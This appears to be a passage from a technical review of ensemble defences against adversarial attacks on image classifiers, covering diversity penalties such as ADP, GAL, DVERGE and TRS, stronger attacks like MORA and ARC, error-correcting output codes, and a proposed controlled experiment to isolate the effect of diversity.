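*TRS* reports better results than six earlier ensemble methods against eight white-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the gradient limit also makes each member harder to fool by itself, because it limits how much a small change to the input can raise the loss. The search for the worst nearby point also resembles adversarial training. An improvement over GAL could therefore come from stronger members, even if they are no more diverse. The paper reports that both parts of the penalty helped, but its tests predate the strongest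 attack on these ensembles.

### Why standard attacks overestimated robustness

That attack came from Yu, Gao and Xu, who also made LAFEAT. Their paper, *MORA* (2022), found that existing attacks, including AutoAttack, overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences to varying degrees. Their own attack reduced the accuracy of most of these defences to near or exactly 0%, with a perturbation limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They give two reasons why earlier attacks had failed.

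**Averaging probabilities can shrink the gradient that attacks use.** The papers on all four defences report results for ensembles that average their members' probabilities. A softmax function turns each member's scores into probabilities, and it is almost flat when the member is confident. With two classes, the probability p of the correct class changes at a rate of p(1 − p) with respect to the score difference, which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A gradient-based attack on the average therefore mostly follows the gradients of the least confident members, and it has almost no gradient to follow if every member is very confident.

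**Members can pull the attack in opposite directions.** Diversity training makes this more likely, because it pushes their gradients apart. In an invented example, an attacker can change one pixel by t, up to 0.8 either way. The two members' margins are

A: 1 − 3t, and B: 1 + 3t − 4t²

At t = 0, A's margin falls as t rises and B's grows at the same rate, so the gradient of their sum is zero and small steps appear harmless. But at t = 0.8, A's margin is −1.4 and B's is 0.84, so the sum is negative and the ensemble is wrong. An attacker who weights A twice as heavily as B gets a nonzero gradient at t = 0 and moves toward this error.

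A random start would avoid this problem because the gradients cancel only at a single point. But in a real image with thousands of pixel values, they could partly cancel over a much larger region.

In the example, B is still correct at t = 0.8, but A is wrong by a larger margin. Yu and colleagues found the same effect in ensembles of eight networks trained with ADP, GAL and DVERGE. When the ensemble summed its members' scores, the MORA attack could make the combined prediction wrong even when most members were right.

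MORA reweights the members' gradients as the attack proceeds. A member's weight depends on how strongly the ensemble's output responds to that member's output, which is meant to measure how easy it is to attack the ensemble through that member. The attack also uses momentum, a changing step size, a normalised loss and several target classes, so reweighting may not explain all of its advantage.

Yu and colleagues also tested ensembles that vote or add up raw scores. Votes, like REGroup's rankings, have no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced each vote with a softmax of the scores divided by 0.1, which is close to a vote but has a gradient. MORA had the highest success rate with all three ways of combining members, and often needed far fewer steps than other attacks.

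**DVERGE kept some robustness to small perturbations.** For ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01, the reported and re-measured accuracies ranged from roughly 56% down to 40% for DVERGE, and from roughly 40% down to 15% for GAL. Weak attacks therefore don't entirely explain DVERGE's diversity. But 0.01 is only a third of the usual limit, and most of the defences had almost no accuracy left at two thirds of the usual limit.

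DVERGE's transfer rate of 3% to 6% at the full 8/255 comes from attacks on one member at a time, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attack on all members at once.

### Choosing one member at random

Some ensembles use one randomly chosen member for each prediction instead of combining them all. This takes no more computation than running one network, and the attacker does not know which member will be used. The ensemble's robust accuracy is the average accuracy of the members on the attacked image, weighted by how often the defender picks each one.

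In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue that the usual evaluation, an adaptive form of PGD, makes randomised ensembles look more robust than they are. Their own attack, ARC, can defeat these ensembles even when adaptive PGD fails. Across several architectures, datasets and training methods, they found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks.

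Cancelling gradients can again mislead the attacker. Suppose the attacker can change an image by any amount t from −1 to 1, which gives member A a margin of 1 − 2t and member B a margin of 1 + 2t. The average margin is always 1, so an attack on the average has no gradient to follow and appears to leave the ensemble 100% accurate. But at t = 1, A's margin is −1 and it misclassifies the image, so accuracy on this image is 50% if the defender picks each member half of the time.

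In this example, averaging the scores would give the right answer for every allowed t. Opposing weaknesses can therefore protect an ensemble that averages its members but not one that picks a member at random. Diversity may still help the random ensemble, since two identical fragile members would both fail, leaving it with 0% accuracy. A single robust network would do better than a random ensemble of either kind.

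NEED, the defence that draws a random group of exits, carries a similar risk, but its evaluation computed attacks against every group of exits, including single ones, which would have revealed the failure in this example. ARC would still be a useful test because it targets the random choice itself.

### Does diversity add to adversarial training?

For a defender with enough compute for adversarial training, whether diversity improves an adversarially trained ensemble matters more than whether it beats an undefended one. The comparison should also use equal compute, since the time spent on a diversity penalty could go towards more training or a larger network.

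The test of ADP comes closest to a comparison at equal training time, because ADP adds only about 10%. Pang and colleagues compared adversarially trained ensembles with and without ADP. These are the ensembles' accuracies on CIFAR-10. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Training | FGSM, 0.04 | BIM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.02 | MIM, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP only | 46.2% | 31.0% | 30.4% | 35.9% |
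| Adversarial training only (PGD) | 43.2% | 27.8% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| Both | 52.8% | 34.0% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

Adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy under every attack, by 3.4 points for PGD. But in the same table, ADP alone beat adversarial training under three of the four attacks. Stronger attacks later broke ADP, while adversarial training has remained effective, so the attacks in the table were probably too weak to rank the two defences. The gain from combining them could also be an artefact of these weak attacks.

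GAL has helped against transferred attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi combined it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples computed on other networks. For ResNet-20 and a perturbation limit of 0.03, accuracy against the iterative attack with momentum rose from 66.5% to 74.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 84.7%. The attacks were computed on a different ensemble, so the result is little evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker.

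In ensembles of five networks, adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images and under transferred attacks, but it reduced robustness to larger white-box perturbations. Yang and colleagues explain the reduced robustness by limited capacity, since a network that learns different fragile patterns has less capacity left for robust ones.

The combination used more compute in this comparison, which should have favoured it. DVERGE alone also takes a lot of compute. With five members, each batch of images requires 50 search steps and 20 training passes, compared with 5 passes for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE takes slightly less compute than adversarial training because the search stops at an intermediate layer. The number of training passes grows roughly with the square of the number of members, because each member trains on images made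 against all the others.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) proposes an efficient ensemble defence for compact networks and tests it with four diversity losses: ADP, DVERGE, a version of GAL that also rewards different predictions, and SoE, a later method. On each of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, DVERGE gave the highest accuracy in four of five tests and SoE in the other. But accuracy never differed by more than 2.3 points between the best and worst losses, so the choice of loss made little difference, even though the four define diversity in very different ways. The comparison doesn't show how the ensemble would perform without a diversity loss.

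*Learning from Peers* (2025) emphasizes cooperation through a method called collaborative ensemble adversarial training. Members that learn from each other do not necessarily become more different, and the same is true of the exits that SAFE-KD trains to agree.

No published comparison, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to establish that diversity improves white-box robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves with equal compute. A convincing comparison would train the same ensemble with and without a diversity penalty, for the same training time, and attack both versions with MORA. It would also include a single larger network that uses the same total compute, since the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is one very large adversarially trained network.

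### Output codes, and what happens when members share layers

Error-correcting output codes are another way to make members differ. Each class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one bit of it. One member might separate animals from vehicles, while another separates cats, ships and trucks from everything else. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword differs from the predicted string in the fewest places.

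If any two codewords differ in at least five places, the ensemble can tolerate any two wrong bits, so an attacker has to flip at least three. The members solve different classification problems by design, so they differ without a diversity penalty.

The protection depends on whether the members share layers. If they all read the same features, as heads on a shared trunk do, an attacker can try to make those features match another class's. If this works, the members produce that class's exact codeword, and error correction can't help because the codeword contains no errors. With independent networks, matching one member's features doesn't match the others', so the attacker has to find a perturbation that flips enough bits across separate networks.

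Some designs nevertheless put all the binary classifiers on a shared feature transform, which saves computation and lets every bit help train the features. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found that fully independent classifiers were more robust under adaptive attacks. This fits the argument about matching features, but independent classifiers also have more parameters unless each one is made smaller, so some of the advantage could come from capacity.

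Separate networks don't guarantee robustness either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke an output-code ensemble as well as ADP. Yu and colleagues cite that result when they say output codes are not robust, and they add that the method's complexity may make the problem worse. Using separate networks therefore seems to help output codes, but not enough to make them robust.

**The four diversity losses would also work differently on a shared trunk.** This is an inference from their formulas, because the experiments described here used only separate networks. Training can satisfy ADP by changing only the heads' last layers, so that the heads rank the wrong classes differently while using the same vulnerable features. A feature-matching attack would still fool all of them.

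GAL and TRS act on the pixel gradients, which a shared trunk can make nearly parallel even when the heads' gradients with respect to the trunk's activations are orthogonal. If the trunk is frozen, the heads may not be able to separate their pixel gradients much without ignoring the activations most sensitive to the pixels, which may also be the most useful for classification.

DVERGE gives the heads contradictory targets if its search matches x′ to x at a layer below both of them. Each head then receives the same activations for both inputs, but has to classify x′ as yₛ while still classifying x correctly. With a frozen trunk, no head can do this when the match is exact and the labels differ. If the trunk can change, training can make such matches harder to find, but that protects all the heads in the same way and amounts to adversarial training of the trunk. To make the heads differ, the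 search would have to use layers that belong to only one of them, and a linear probe has no hidden layers of its own.

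## Why can measured diversity rise while robustness does not?

Heads can differ in ways that do nothing to stop an attacker. A head may become less confident, two heads may shift their scores in opposite directions, or an early head may be worse than a late one. Each of these raises at least one common measure of diversity. The main experiments on lost confidence and opposite shifts measured performance without any attack, so applying their results to robustness is an inference.

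### Heads that become less confident

One way to measure diversity compares the loss of the averaged prediction with the losses of the individual members:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

Diversity is zero if all members make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions differ more. More diversity lowers the ensemble's loss, but only if the members' own losses stay the same.

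When the members are already confident and correct, diversity can't rise much without making at least one of them worse. Suppose two heads each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 95%. Neither probability can rise by more than 5 points, so the two can differ widely only if at least one falls. If one falls to 55%, diversity rises from 0 to 0.04, but the average probability drops to 75%, the ensemble's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.29, and its margin, measured in probabilities, shrinks from 0.90 to 0.50.

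In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested how often this cost outweighs the benefit. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, mostly with four members of the same architecture. They added one of four diversity terms to the usual loss, with a weight that either rewarded or penalised diversity. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and DenseNet.

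| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding diversity | Helped 73% of 86 ensembles | Hurt 61% of 134 ensembles, with no significant change in another 29% |
| Penalising diversity | Hurt 56% of 82 ensembles | Did no harm in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy without a diversity term, 71.10% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.16% with a strong one.

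Rewarding diversity can do harm because training cannot single out the predictions that would otherwise be wrong, so it also changes correct ones. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward produced the most disagreement. This was true for both small and large networks, but small networks make more uncertain and wrong predictions, which disagreement can improve. The reward did less harm to large networks when they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities.

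In a self-ensemble, a diversity term might do little harm at the early heads and a lot at the late ones. The late heads of a ResNet-152 are confident and mostly right, like the large networks in the study, while its early heads make many uncertain predictions, like the small ones. ADP avoids part of the harm by leaving the correct class out of its diversity measure, though its entropy term still moves probability away from that class. Abe and colleagues list ADP among the methods whose benefits appeared only in small networks.

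Even when diversity didn't make the members worse, selecting for it could mean passing over better ones. Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,400 ensembles by mixing architectures from a pool of trained networks. At the same average member loss, a mixed ensemble usually did slightly better than one with a single architecture. But choosing better members helped far more than choosing different ones, and the best members made nearly identical predictions. Among random forests, which average many decision trees, the most diverse forest instead did best.

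A diversity term can cancel its own benefit under attack if it lowers the margin. For the ten linear heads discussed earlier, reducing the cosine between their gradients from 0.5 to 0.3 means an attack must be 22% larger to defeat their average, but an 18% smaller margin cancels that gain.

Lower confidence doesn't always make a network easier to attack, though, because rescaling its scores changes its confidence but not its decision boundary. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the gradient, which Abe and colleagues didn't measure. But their large ensembles also lost accuracy, which rescaling can't cause, so the ensemble must have lost its entire margin on some images.

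### Heads that shift in opposite directions

Another way to get members to complement each other is to train the whole ensemble as one model, by minimising the loss of its averaged prediction. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared this with training each member separately. On ImageNet, joint training was less accurate for all eight architectures tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 62.7% accuracy with joint training and 68.1% with separate training.

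"Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion" describes how an ensemble's measured diversity can rise while its prediction stays the same. In learner collusion, members shift their predictions in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel in the average.

An invented example shows what such a shift can do to measurements under attack. Two heads classify a photo of a cat, each with a margin of 1 − t, where t is the size of the attacker's change and can be at most 1.2. Any attack that fools one head also fools the other, so the transfer rate is 100%. Now add 0.5 to the first head's score for "cat" and subtract 0.5 from the second's. The margins become

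1.5 − t, and 0.5 − t

The attacker can fool the second head, but the first still has a margin of 0.3 at the largest allowed change, so transfer has fallen from 100% to zero. The average margin is still 1 − t, so any change larger than 1 still fools the average. The first head hasn't become more robust in general either, because an extra 0.5 for "cat" makes it easier to fool on photos of dogs. Adding constants doesn't change the gradients, so the cosine between the two heads' gradients stays at 1, which would show that the heads are still vulnerable in the same direction.

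Whether training encourages such shifts depends on how strongly it rewards diversity. Jeffares and colleagues used an objective that can vary this:

average loss of the members − β · diversity

With β = 0 the members train separately, and with β = 1 the objective is the ensemble's own loss. Take two members that predict the same number, use squared error as the loss, and shift one prediction up by b and the other down by b. The average loss and the diversity both rise by b², so the objective changes by

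(1 − β)b²

When β is below 1, this penalty keeps the members together. When β is exactly 1, shifts of any size do not change the objective. When β is above 1, the objective can fall without limit as the members move apart, and Jeffares and colleagues prove this for a wide range of losses.

Their experiments fit the formula. On four regression datasets, test-set diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Subtracting each member's constant shift, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1. The other half could be real diversity or shifts that vary from one input to the next. Removing a few members at random hurt jointly trained ensembles much more, as one would expect if members had to cancel each other's errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,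 joint training widened the gap between training and test loss.

NEO-KD and most of the other defences described so far keep a separate classification loss for each member, which discourages large shifts. A strong diversity reward could still outweigh this loss.

### Is collusion the reason joint training fails?

Two papers from late 2026 dispute this explanation. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, point out that if diversity rises while the ensemble's prediction stays the same, the members' average loss must rise by exactly as much. The formula above is consistent with this, since a shift brings no gain at β = 1. Joint training would then permit collusion but not reward it.

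They also report a case where joint training works. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds from magnetic recordings of a listener's brain, and averaged its scores over many recordings of the same sound before computing the loss. With 100 recordings per sound, this gave a balanced accuracy of 64.1%. Averaging the recordings themselves gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards gave 11.3%. The jointly trained network made more extreme predictions on single recordings, but the average of these predictions worked well on new data. Joint training did best in six of seven settings. The exception was a task with imagined digits, where separate training reached 52.6% and joint training 41.8%.

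This is weak evidence against collusion in a self-ensemble. The "members" were copies of one network given different recordings, so they shared the same weights, and the network couldn't add a constant to one member's scores and subtract it from another's. Heads at different depths can do this because they have their own weights.

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, propose that joint training fails because some members hardly learn. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, each training example affects member j in proportion to

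pⱼ / (p₁ + … + p_N)

where pⱼ is the probability that the member gives to the correct label. If two heads give it 90% and 1%, the weaker head gets only 1.1% of the training signal. It needs the most correction and receives almost none. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation.

They found it in ensembles of eight small add-on modules for a language model, trained jointly to answer multiple-choice questions. One module's share was below 1% on three quarters of the 10,042 test questions from one benchmark, where an equal share would be 12.5%. In another model, pure joint training had the highest ensemble loss even on the training data. This differs from the account by Jeffares and colleagues, in which joint training can reach a low training loss but generalises poorly.

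The remedy is to add the members' individual losses to the training objective with a small weight. With a weight of 0.1, the weaker head in the example would get 6% of the signal instead of 1.1%. That weight improved the ensemble's loss on new questions for all four language models tested, and substantially for three. Jeffares and colleagues studied the same mixed objective and also found that most of the damage occurs close to pure joint training. The two explanations may each be right in different settings.

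Early exits would be especially prone to starvation because they start out weaker than late ones. An exit that barely learns would also increase measured diversity, because its predictions would correlate only weakly with those of the other exits.

Neither paper tested attacks, but the results of one experiment with adversarial training are consistent with theirs. Philippon and Gagné trained an output-code ensemble of 16 binary classifiers on CIFAR-10, using either adversarial examples computed against the whole ensemble or separate ones computed for each classifier. With two attack steps during training, accuracy without an attack was nearly equal (80.5% and 80.7%). Under PGD, it was 34.2% with examples for the whole ensemble and 41.6% with individual ones. More attack steps against the whole ensemble brought little improvement.

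They attribute this to the number of classifiers an attack has to fool. Any two codewords differed in at least eight bits, so an attack could change the prediction by flipping only four. The other twelve classifiers then trained on images that weren't designed to fool them. The experiment shows that training classifiers only through their combined prediction can leave them easier to fool, but it doesn't vary diversity itself.

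### Early heads that are simply worse

Heads at different depths usually differ in accuracy, and this alone lowers their error correlation. In the earlier example, two heads that were each right on 90 of 100 images and shared 5 mistakes had an error correlation of 0.44. Suppose these are late heads, and compare one of them with an early head that is right on only 60 images and shares all 10 of the late head's mistakes. The early head cannot correct any of those mistakes, yet the error correlation is 0.41, slightly lower than for the two late heads, which can each correct 5 of the other's mistakes.

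Adding a weak head to a vote can lower both the error correlation and the vote's accuracy. Suppose there are only two classes, and the two late heads just described vote with a third head. The late heads agree on the correct class for 85 images and on the wrong class for 5, so the third head decides only the remaining 10. The table compares two invented candidates for the third head. Another late head is right on 6 of those 10 images, and an early head is right on 4.

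| | Late head | Early head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the third head | 90% | 60% |
| Mistakes shared with each late head | 5 | 6 |
| Disagreement with each late head | 10% | 38% |
| Error correlation with each late head | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 91% | 89% |

The early head looks far more diverse by either measure, but a vote that includes it is less accurate than a single late head. The kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond chance, also makes the early head look more diverse, falling from 0.44 with the late head to 0.10 with the early one. Liu and colleagues warn that the ensembles with the lowest kappa values may not be the most accurate. In their experience, kappa is more useful for rejecting ensembles whose members are too similar.

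Something like this probably happened in SEViT, which lost accuracy on unaltered retinal photographs when five early heads could outvote the original output.

The early head also helps an attacker because it is already wrong on 40 of the 100 images. On those images, the attacker needs to fool at most one late head. A third late head in its place would already be wrong on only 10 images. A weak head may still be worth including if attacks on the late heads rarely fool it too. On the other 60 images, the early head is right before the attack, and if it stays right, the attacker has to fool both late heads. Whether including the early head improves robustness overall depends on how hard it is to fool in a joint attack, which neither its clean accuracy nor its error correlation measures.

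The usual fix is to give weaker heads less weight. But an attacker can then concentrate on the heads with the most weight, and the early heads contribute less to any protection that the difference in depth provides.

### The best case for diversity

The experiments by Philippon and Gagné also provide some of the best evidence that differences between members help under attack. They built output-code ensembles in which each feature extractor, made of nine convolutional layers, served four, two or one of the binary classifiers. The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of their L-infinity attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

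| Classifiers per feature extractor | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| 1 (no sharing) | 26.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

They also counted how many bits the attacks flipped. With shared extractors, the distribution of counts peaked at the minimum distance between codewords, as expected if the attack had changed the whole codeword to that of another class. With separate 16-bit classifiers, the distribution had no such peak, and attacks often flipped barely enough bits to succeed. The separate classifiers therefore failed together less often, which is the kind of diversity that matters for a joint attack.

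Using separate networks can't fully explain the 16-bit ensemble's robustness. An ordinary ensemble of 16 separate networks, all trained to recognise the same ten classes, had almost no accuracy left under the strongest attacks. It had as many members as the 16-bit ensemble and nearly the same architecture, so giving each member a different task seems to have helped.

Other differences could account for part of the gain. The binary classifiers used a different loss and trained for 1,000 epochs, compared with 400 for the ordinary networks. The ensemble without sharing had four times as many feature extractors as the one with the most sharing, and it was less accurate without an attack, at 85.8% compared with 88.5%. Philippon and Gagné used several adaptive attacks and found that accuracy fell to about zero at a limit of 0.08, but they didn't use a gradient-free attack, so some masking is still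 possible.

Other support for diversity is less direct. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier research in which two diversity measures, cosine similarity and double fault, correlated strongly with robustness. Double fault is the share of inputs that both members get wrong, so it also depends on their accuracy. Two members with independent errors have a double fault of 9% if each is wrong on 30% of inputs, but only 1% if each is wrong on 10%. The correlation between double fault and robustness could therefore show only that more accurate members make more robust ensembles.

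*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for including diversity in the training objective. Its analysis suggests that a defender can reduce the expected loss under attack either by lowering the ensemble's training loss or by raising its diversity. According to the paper, however, these two goals conflict, because maximising diversity can make the ensemble underfit. The analysis is compatible with the results of Abe and colleagues, but it does not establish whether any particular weight on diversity gives a net gain.

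### A test that would isolate diversity

No published study appears to have separated the effect of diversity from these other effects in heads that share a trunk. NEO-KD's ablation comes close by removing the orthogonal term from otherwise similar networks, but it doesn't match the networks' margins or attack the combined prediction. Studies of separate networks often change several things at once. For example, *LOTOS* (2024) describes an approach that adds diversity between the members' internal features and also trains on faster but weaker attacks, so a change in robustness could come from either.

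A controlled test could work like this:

1. Train many copies of one network, with the same heads at the same depths, the same starting weights, the same adversarial training and the same total compute.
2. Vary only the weight of the diversity term. Include zero and, as Abe and colleagues did, negative values that push the heads to agree.
3. Measure each head's clean accuracy and its margin divided by the size of its gradient. Compare networks in which these match, for instance by choosing suitable checkpoints on a validation set.
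4. Attack each head alone, then all heads jointly and the combined prediction directly. The joint attacks should try different weights for the heads and include a smooth substitute for any vote or ranking.
5. Repeat the tests with a gradient-free attack and with perturbations transferred from the other networks. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails.

The most informative number would be the share of images on which an attacker can fool each head separately but can't fool the ensemble with any single perturbation. Stronger individual heads can't explain the ensemble's robustness on those images, because an attacker can fool every one of them. If a diversity term raises robust accuracy but not this share, the heads have probably just become harder to fool individually, as NEO-KD's transfer maps suggest.

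Running the test with both a frozen and a trainable trunk would be useful. If the trunk is frozen, any change must come from the heads, but they may not be able to differ much. Training the trunk lets the diversity term change the shared features as well, but it may also make the trunk more robust, which would protect even identical heads.

With matched margins, the test shows whether diversity helps when it doesn't lower the margins. A defender choosing a training method also needs the unmatched comparison, because a real diversity term may lower the margins enough to outweigh its benefit. Both comparisons need a large sample. Near 45% accuracy, the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Using the same images for both would reduce this error, but results also vary between training runs, so detecting a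 gain of one or two points would take several runs at each setting.
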